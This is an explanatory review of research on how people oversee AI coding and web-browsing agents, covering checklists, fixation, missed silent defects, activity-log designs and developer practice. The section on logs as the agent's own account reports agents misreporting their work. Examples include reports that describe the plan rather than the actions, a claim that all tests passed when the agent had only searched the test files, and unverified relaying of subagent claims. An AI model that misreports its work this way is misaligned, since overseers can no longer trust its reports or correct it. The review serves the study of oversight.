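### Checklists and "What else could it be?"

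There is strong evidence that checklists help people carry out the right steps in a known emergency. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated crises, some with checklists and some without. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them.

That trial mainly measured whether teams followed the recommended treatment, which is a different problem from noticing that the diagnosis is wrong. At Kegworth, the pilots carried out the shutdown procedure accurately on the wrong engine. Their checklists contained a safeguard, since severe vibration called for a shutdown only if the engine instruments were also abnormal. But the crew had already decided which engine was at fault and chose a checklist to match. The manual also gave no guidance for vibration and smoke together.

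A checklist might work better if it required evidence before an irreversible step. For example, it could require both pilots to read out each engine's vibration level before either of them cut the fuel. This would have addressed the evidence missing from the diagnosis at Kegworth, although a hurried crew can skip any checklist.

Asking "What else could it be?" is meant to bring alternatives to mind. But among the 39 trainees, the vagabonds had the most alternatives and did not solve the problem. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation could turn more of them into vagabonds.

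Trials of such advice have had mixed results. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino et al., 2014), teaching medical students to recognise biases and deliberately look for other diagnoses did not reduce their biases. A structured exercise was more successful in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (Mamede et al., 2010). Doctors who had recently seen a similar-looking case tended to repeat its diagnosis, but they did better after going back over the evidence for and against each possibility.

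These doctors were working through written cases, where the patient does not get worse while the doctor thinks. For emergencies, Rudolph worked with anaesthesia teachers at Harvard to develop a technique to counter fixation, and trained people to use it. Rudolph revised the underlying theory and some of the measures after the first test, so the work is better evidence for the different patterns of failure than for the technique.

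The most promising version of the question is which test would distinguish the leading diagnosis from the next most likely one. The adaptive trainees came closest to doing this, since they considered several diagnoses and took enough steps to rule some out. Similarly, a developer whose agent reports that it has fixed a fault could run a test that should fail if the original explanation was wrong.

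### Is fixation visible only in hindsight?

Observers can call someone fixated only if they know the person was wrong. A trainee who kept returning to the blocked tube, the correct diagnosis, and ignored every other suggestion would have looked decisive. In the model, the process that locks in a wrong diagnosis also helps the doctor hold on to the right one. Critics could reasonably conclude that "fixation" just means persistence that ended badly.

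Accident reports make this problem worse because they leave out pilots who dismiss an odd gauge reading and turn out to be right. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can say whether a crew that dismissed a reading was unusually stubborn or following a habit that usually works.

Trimble recognised part of this difficulty, writing that once the shuddering had stopped, only "an exceptional crew" would have doubted that closing the throttle had cured it. Such doubt is therefore a poor standard for judging an ordinary crew. The investigators found no sign that the pilots had responded to stress abnormally.

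Simulations avoid some of these problems. Researchers decide in advance what is wrong with the patient and give everyone the same evidence, so they can compare people who persisted with people who changed their minds. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) gave the shortcomings of retrospective analysis as one reason for using a simulator. But the researchers still know the correct diagnosis while they classify what people did.

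A fairer criterion is whether people looked for evidence that could have shown they were wrong. An observer can judge this without knowing the outcome, by counting how many different tests someone completed or noting whether they repeated the same one. The Kegworth crew did not meet this standard in the first minute, because they had been trained to evaluate all the evidence before shutting down an engine, and their manual contained the same instruction. It is much harder to criticise them for not questioning the diagnosis later, since by then most of the evidence they could see supported it.

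## Programmers who missed a coding agent's hidden errors, 2026

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a laboratory study of 36 programmers and a coding agent, knowing in advance what would expose them. This made it easier to establish whether people had looked for evidence that could have proved them wrong, which is hard to do after an accident. The programmers failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects. In most of these cases they had checked the agent's work in some way, and in most they felt confident about it.

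The experiment grew out of interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of them said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers wanted to know whether people would find errors without such a jolt, and how long the effect of one would last.

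### Correct, silently wrong or visibly broken

Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as combining class timetables or totalling members' charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the program file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the task brief. Before they handed over a task, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

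The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

One task was to add up each member's charges, taking account of approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A member who had paid $50 and got it all back would still have a total of $50.

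### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks. In 40 tasks they examined a task-specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects another way, at least one by reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%).

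The table uses the refund task to show what each outcome could look like.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks | Example from the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks | 6 | Handing over the code as soon as it passes |
| Participant made only a general check | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" the code |
| Participant tested a different risk | 5 | Testing a cancelled charge, which the program handles correctly |
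| Participant produced revealing evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 | Entering a charge and an equal refund, and accepting a total that isn't zero |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Seeing that refunds are ignored, and handing over code that still gets them wrong |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 | Correcting the refund rule and confirming that the total is now zero |

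More than half of the misses came from general checks. Rerunning someone else's example tests only what that person thought to include. In a different task, which involved merging duplicate labels, one participant noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", wrote a test for that requirement, and caught a defect when the code failed it.

Several people left part of the checking to the agent. One asked it to handle "edge cases", the unusual inputs on which programs often fail, and another had it write tests and then ran them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests are not independent evidence when the AI has written both the tests and the code. An agent that misunderstands the refund rule, for example, may write a test that expects the wrong total. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when they compared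 a chart and a map that both took the ship's position from one receiver. Tests written by an agent can still be useful, but the programmer has to know what they cover.

Deciding whether a check was general or relevant took some judgement. One researcher coded all the messages and test inputs, and a second independently coded about a quarter of them and agreed 75% of the time. Different coders might therefore have produced somewhat different counts for the individual stages, but the number of defects fixed doesn't depend on this coding.

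### Feeling thorough and being thorough

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Confidence, one of the two measures of perceived oversight, was almost useless as a sign of effective oversight. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. First-round confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results made little difference; the second-round averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

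People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave this rating after the task, so finding an error may have made them feel thorough.

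Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. They may have found the defect because they looked longer, or they may have spent the extra time repairing it.

A different experiment separates these explanations because its participants had nothing to repair. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code specifying what must be true of the function's result. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct. They took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Some of the extra time in the coding-agent study may therefore have gone into finding the defect.

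Kaufman and Murali's participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected by chance. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, but they leaned towards accepting. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In the most extreme case, only 10% of participants noticed that the assertion was incorrect. The function returned the elements that two lists had in common, each listed once, but the assertion kept duplicates from the first list.

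Plain-English explanations did not help overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were more confident than when they had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5), and less accurate than when the comment was complete. An agent's closing message could have the same effect if it is true but omits an important condition. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models by 2026 standards, so the experiment is better evidence of how people judge assertions than of how often current models get them wrong.

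*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier example of the mismatch between confidence and quality, a 2023 study in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than others but believed it was more secure. Confidence in the tool may also affect how much people check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of knowledge workers in which those more confident in a generative AI tool scrutinised its output less.

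### Can sensors tell who is paying attention?

A machine might be able to detect when people have checked too little, even if they can't tell themselves. Participants in the coding-agent study wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart and breathing. The researchers also recorded every keystroke and cursor movement.

Overall, participants' eyes came to rest fewer times per minute on tasks where they fixed the silent defect than on tasks where they missed it (147 against 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, these fixations were slightly more frequent on the successful task. A warning system built on the overall averages could have flagged those people at the wrong moments. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones, and mainly reflected people calming down over the session.

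Typing was a better indicator. When participants fixed a defect, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read or think. But someone looking at a phone doesn't type either, so a tool that treated pauses in typing as proof of attention could easily be wrong.

*AI Assisted Coding Registered Report* (2026) found that skin conductance, which rises with arousal, correlated with programmers' performance when they worked alone but not when they used AI. A sensor that works for ordinary programming may therefore be of little use for monitoring someone who supervises an agent.

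### Skill helped, but familiarity with agents did not

The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did.

In contrast, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience or Python skill predicted how well people judged assertions. The results may differ because their participants answered an online questionnaire, while those working with the agent could run the code and design tests, which gave skilled programmers more ways to use what they knew. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were also very small, so the association with skill needs confirmation.

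If skill does matter, agents create a problem by letting people produce code they could not have written. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, and accepted the code after running the tests. Such gaps in understanding can also affect later work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that an experiment by Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, with extending the program alone corresponding to taking over from automation.

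### After a visible failure

Participants readily noticed the errors that failed the automatic checks. To see whether this made them more careful, Dissanayake and colleagues looked at the next silent defect in the same round. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when they came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

A single success may therefore be enough to undo the effect of a failure, but the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from six people. If they had fixed two defects instead of one, a standard test on the counts would not have found a significant difference. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

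Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round (39%) or after it (40%). This comparison is inconclusive because everyone had seen a visible failure by the second round, including people whose silent defect came first.

Participants improved more clearly between rounds, fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds but became better at interpreting the results. In tasks where they had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

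The results shown between rounds may have caused this. One participant thought all three tasks had gone well but had failed one, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions", and checked more carefully from then on. A visible failure shows that the agent can be wrong, but also that the automatic checks catch its mistakes, which could even make people rely on the checks more. Learning that code with an error has passed the checks, however, gives people a reason to distrust a pass. In Manzey's experiments in Berlin, too, one early wrong diagnosis made people less likely to follow another.

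This explanation is untested, because all participants saw their results and had also practiced on three tasks. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing only half of the participants their results.

### Some errors were much easier to catch

The overall success rate of 39% conceals large differences between tasks. The table gives the results for the versions with a silent defect.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence out of 5 |
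|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left members out of their second and later classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
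| Merge duplicate class labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect in the timetable task was one extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". Participants spent longer on this task than on the refund task (8.7 minutes on average against 6.1), but almost all of them missed the defect. Longer work was associated with success overall, but time alone did not make up for failing to think of the right test.

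With different defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 70%, so the study is better evidence of how checking fails than of how often programmers miss agents' errors in general.

The rate could be higher or lower in real work. Each task involved a single function that a participant could read in full. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. However, participants had nothing to lose by missing a defect, and one said more effort seemed unnecessary because the tasks "felt low stakes". Developers may check more carefully if a mistake would cost their customers money.

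The researchers also planted the defects instead of waiting for an agent to make its own mistakes. Two defects in six tasks is a high rate, and people might look even less often if errors were rare.

### The effort of checking

People may not notice how much effort checking takes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read Java code with and without an AI chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when the main task takes more attention.

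The students' reactions were 11.2% slower when they had the chatbot, even though the researchers left out periods of typing. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, which they took without it. The students rated their workload the same in both conditions. They also understood the code about equally well, although most scores were so high that the quiz could hardly have shown a benefit.

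Fan and colleagues tested 60 people on three Python tasks, using several kinds of AI assistant or none. According to *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper by CHI 2026 map, the assistants reduced workload and improved speed and correctness, but stress and fatigue increased over the tasks, partly because of the effort of checking. Fan and colleagues estimated this effort from signs such as failed runs, repeated code changes and pauses. In the coding-agent study, pauses in typing were associated with success, so a tool that tried to remove all such effort might also remove some of the thinking that finds errors.

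*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes how four software engineers put in less effort as a single task went on. They used a coding agent to write a script that would copy data between spreadsheets. The engineers worked carefully while planning, but once the agent was producing long stretches of text, two of them looked around the room and a third made the remark in the title. At the end, they mostly judged the spreadsheet and ignored the code that had produced it.

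The engineers then answered questions without access to their screens, much as in a freeze probe. None knew how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Anyone could look up the number of functions, but not understanding what the code does is more serious. With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of this lack of understanding was due to the agent.

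None of these three studies shows that tiredness makes programmers miss more silent defects. In the coding-agent study, people did better in the second half of the session. Tiredness could still matter over a working day or months. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time. Some reported that they had become less cautious, and others that they were spending more and more time on checking.

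### Fixation, or a search that ended too soon?

Most of the people who missed a silent defect were probably not fixated, because fixation means holding on to a belief against the evidence. Participants who made no extra check, made only a general one, or tested a sensible but unrelated risk ended their search too soon, before they had seen anything to contradict their belief that the code worked.

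The best candidates for fixation are the five tasks in which participants produced revealing evidence but did not recognise the defect. Even these are uncertain, because nobody asked the participants at the time how they interpreted the output. They might have explained it away, or looked at it without taking it in, like the operators in Berlin who opened the right readings and still followed wrong advice. In the four tasks where participants recognised the defect but didn't fix it, they had already revised their assessment, so their difficulty was with the repair.

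A different kind of study gives better evidence that programmers become fixated when they use AI. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, labelled those that seemed biased, and noted which ones the programmer later had to undo, redo or discard. Of the 15 categories of bias, fixation led to the most reversals, in 43.4% of cases.

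The researchers' fixation category groups several related biases, so it may be broader than the definition used here. They also labelled biases from recordings that showed how each action turned out, which could have made decisions that later failed look more stubborn. A reversal means that the programmer eventually noticed the problem, so the figure for reversals would not include a fixation that lasted beyond the end of the hour.

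Debugging probably gives fixation more opportunity to develop, because the programmer knows something is wrong and has to explain it. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned programmers to repair faulty programs with or without AI. Every attempted fix was judged by a program prover, which checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. A programmer can hardly believe the work is finished while the prover rejects it, but a rejected fix doesn't necessarily discredit the explanation behind it. If the AI suggests a wrong cause early on, the programmer could blame the details of the repair and keep trying versions of the same idea. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which code from the assistant Copilot sometimes led to "debugging rabbit holes", though that phrase alone doesn't show whether people were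 fixated on one explanation.

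## Checking a web-browsing agent from its activity log, 2026

Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, but someone overseeing an agent that has compared ticket prices or searched a recipe site has to either repeat the search or judge the answer from the activity log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people judge answers this way and then tried to design a log that would make it easier.

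They used Magentic-UI, an open-source interface to an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It is meant to keep people in control of imperfect agents with little effort, according to *Magentic-UI* (2025). Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs their approval for actions it cannot reverse.

A text panel lists the task, the steps of the plan and, under each step, the agent's actions and its reasons for them. The user can collapse a step into a short summary, and a final answer appears at the end. A second panel shows the live browser while the agent is using it and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

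### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents but new to Magentic-UI, ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

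In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The browser view was next to the log, so the participant either did not look at the cart or did not take in what was there. Like the map on the Royal Majesty, the log displayed the expected state instead of the real one. The order was still wrong when the task ended. Outside a study, the participant would probably have discovered the error when the food arrived.

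The aquarium failures were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

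In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the heading was on the screen. A log of actions has no entry for a step the agent never took, so a reader would have to think of the missing step unprompted.

### When the user's criteria change

Whether some of these answers were wrong depended on what the participant wanted. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as an average or weekend prices only. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more failures.

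Users also can't easily predict which assumptions an agent will make. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family were residents. On the aquarium's site, where visitors must tick an extra box to claim the resident price, it assumed they were not. Someone who had checked the first answer would have no reason to expect the opposite assumption in the second.

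Participants also changed their minds. Several added dishes after seeing the menu, and others wanted a different format once they saw the result. One received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that five was "probably good enough".

That participant knew the state of the work, so this was not a failure of awareness. But an observer can't easily tell whether someone never cared about the sixth recipe or has lowered the standard to fit the result. An interface could keep the original request on display and record each change to it, so that a user's decision to accept less would at least be explicit.

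### Three shorter versions of the log

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries to go beside it. The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows showing their order. The citation version was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification version was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

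Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, each reviewed three finished tasks in every format. The agent's answers to two of the three were wrong. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
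|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements of wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right judgements of correct answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average review time | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Participants' estimate for doing the task by hand | 7.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

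The specification did best on errors and was slightly ahead of the citation version in preference, but each format was tested on different tasks. The citation and specification sets, unlike the flowchart set, each included a wrong answer saying that nothing met the criteria, which may have made people suspicious in any format.

With the specification, people also spent longer on the review than they thought the whole task would take them by hand. Thinking aloud slowed them down, but the comparison suggests that careful checking can use up most of the time an agent saves.

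Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI log last for preference, at 3.00. But the eight who also ranked how well each display would support checking put the full log first. Those eight seem to have valued having the detail available more than reading it.

### Why a sensible process persuaded people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured by the evidence for each criterion, although some had not opened all the screenshots.

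This reasoning is flawed because most sensible plans can lead to either a right or a wrong answer. An agent that visits the right museum's website and copies last year's price produces the same flowchart as one that copies this year's, because the flowchart doesn't show which price the agent copied.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 60% of its answers right. Its plan looks sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and in 85% of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise the reader's estimate that the answer is right from 60% to only 63%, so it is a mistake to treat the absence of anything strange as strong evidence of a right answer. An odd-looking plan should lower the estimate to 33%, so a strange process is a good reason for suspicion. Some participants caught errors that way. One noticed that the agent had recommended hikes for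 families without reading the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children.

People still needed some account of the process. Several found the specification confusing because it was not tied to the order of events. They went back to the full log eight times when using the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

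For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. The assumptions had similar links. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks each, four with this interface and four with a copy of the standard log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. One put the saving from passes to a Philadelphia museum at $195 when it was $265.

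Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard log and 77% with the checklist. Readers can work out the source of the difference from the other figures that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Standard log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
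| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The checklist did not help anyone catch more errors. The whole gain in accuracy was two correct answers that people no longer rejected.

Confidence also became less informative with the checklist. With the standard log, people who accepted a correct answer were on average 1.4 points more confident than those who accepted a wrong one. This difference disappeared with the checklist, so doubt would no longer have been a useful cue to check again.

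The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The tick made the claim look as if someone had checked it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

### What Hedges' g measures, and what 12 people can show

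The researchers express these differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and old interface, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a correction for small samples. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the checklist, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the effect before correction is −0.67. Multiplying by the correction, about 0.97, gives −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen catch with the checklist would be quicker than one with the standard log about 68% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The value of *g* was 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence in missed errors.

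Twelve participants are usually enough to show that a problem exists. If a quarter of users are prone to a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of twelve makes it is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. They are too few to measure how large an effect is. The 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, were wide:

- From −1.54 to 0.12 for the time taken to catch an error, so the checklist could have saved a great deal of time or cost a little.
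- From −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, which allows for moderate harm or a large benefit.
- From 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in missed errors, which only just excludes no effect.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow for time and confidence, because the calculation treats each judgement as independent. The 22 missed errors came from at most 12 people, and someone confident on one task is likely to be confident on the next. The study found "no meaningful gain in accuracy", but it did not rule one out.

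The participants also knew they were there to judge answers, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several doubted they would make that effort in everyday life. In ordinary use, people might catch fewer errors with either interface.

### The log as the agent's own account

An activity log includes screenshots and a list of commands, which are recorded regardless of what the agent writes about them. It also includes the agent's own account of its reasons, its summaries and its final answer, which people prefer to read.

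Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans, recorded actions and closing reports in thousands of real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is expected because a report has to be shorter than the work. But the reports left out about as much whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, so a reader could not take an unusually sketchy report as a warning.

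When an agent had followed its plan, its report implied a sequence of actions closer to what it had done. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. If browsing agents do the same, a reader who accepts an answer because the process looks reasonable may be judging the process the agent intended. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it does not show that the reports were wrong about results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did find some reports that were, including one in which an agent said all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files.

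Most errors of this kind overstate what the agent accomplished. Yang and colleagues found this in 69% of the misleading claims they collected from coding agents. In 10.3% of the user failure reports analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the agent had misstated what it did. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged. *MCAIR* (2026) treats false reports of success as a mismatch between report and execution, not as evidence of intentional deception, but the overseer has the same problem in either case.

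The browsing agents in the second and third studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models have since surpassed these, but they still misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe the problem in their own models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

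### Detail or summary

Few people read the recording itself, although that is the obvious remedy. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or had too much information. Watching the agent live is no easier. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

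Much of a web agent's activity log is irrelevant to checking its answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three were evidence. The rest were page loading, dead ends and failed attempts.

Cutting the other nine steps would make the log readable, but someone has to decide which three to keep. Zhang and colleagues gave this job to a language model, which found 86% of the relevant pages. It also sometimes treated its own reasoning as text from a page. A missing page could contradict the answer, and someone reading the shortened log wouldn't know the page existed.

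### Later displays

HANSEL, the system Zhang and colleagues built on this selection, opens the chosen web pages with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and the evidence highlighted. The user can then change a filter and see what happens, with access to the website itself as well as the agent's description of it.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that had source links and a step-by-step log. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Confidence rose from 4.82 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people had checked only that the agent took the expected actions. The results for the Magentic-UI checklist were similar,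 so the rise in confidence with that checklist is less likely to have been a fluke.

TaskVM, described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), relies less on the agent's account. It shows the value the user wants next to the value currently on the application's screen, and a separate checker looks at fresh screenshots before the system marks a task as complete. In the pizza case, this should have exposed the two-item cart. In the system's benchmark, though, the agent and the checker ran on the same underlying model, so they might misread a page in the same way.

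Thirty-seven people tried TaskVM and a chat display with identical recordings of an agent's work. TaskVM increased their trust in the agent more clearly than it improved their understanding or control. They rated their trust at 5.54 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat display. They answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with the chat display, but only eight people answered such questions in both conditions. Of those eight, three did better with TaskVM, two did worse and three did the same. When participants had to intervene, they succeeded in 18 of 35 cases with each display.

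Better layouts have produced clearer gains when people know what they are looking for. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people factual questions about agents' runs, such as how the agent spent its time and which files it produced. With a clearer display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, report that a visual record of a coding agent's run helped people understand the run and diagnose errors better than an ordinary log did. People can use a question or a known failure to decide where to search, but the participant with the pizza order had no such help.

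Other displays have been tested only by asking users to rate them. Experts gave the diagrams in *Graph of Trace* (2026) 4.43 out of 5 for how easily they could follow the agent's work, and the five people who tried *TraceView* (2026) mostly considered it more efficient than raw logs. Such ratings can show that a display is pleasant to use, but not necessarily that it helps people correct errors. Participants rated HANSEL significantly better for identifying problems in an answer, yet they corrected only two more wrong answers out of 28 with it.

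## Developers supervising agents at work

The people who tried HANSEL and the Magentic-UI checklist knew their task was to check answers. At work, developers decide for themselves how closely to check an agent, and they usually have other things to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise agents. All used agents for professional work at least once a week, and twelve used them daily.

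The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are also limited to what the developers remembered and were willing to admit.

### Before, during and after the run

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. They wrote files of standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. Some put a lot of time into this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little real control either way. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

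The developers also planned the work with the agent. They went back and forth over a draft plan, split the task into parts small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer learned to do this after agents made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another part.

The hard part of planning was knowing how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code for exactly that journey, whereas a human colleague would probably have guessed that the developer wanted a general setting for the length of a stop.

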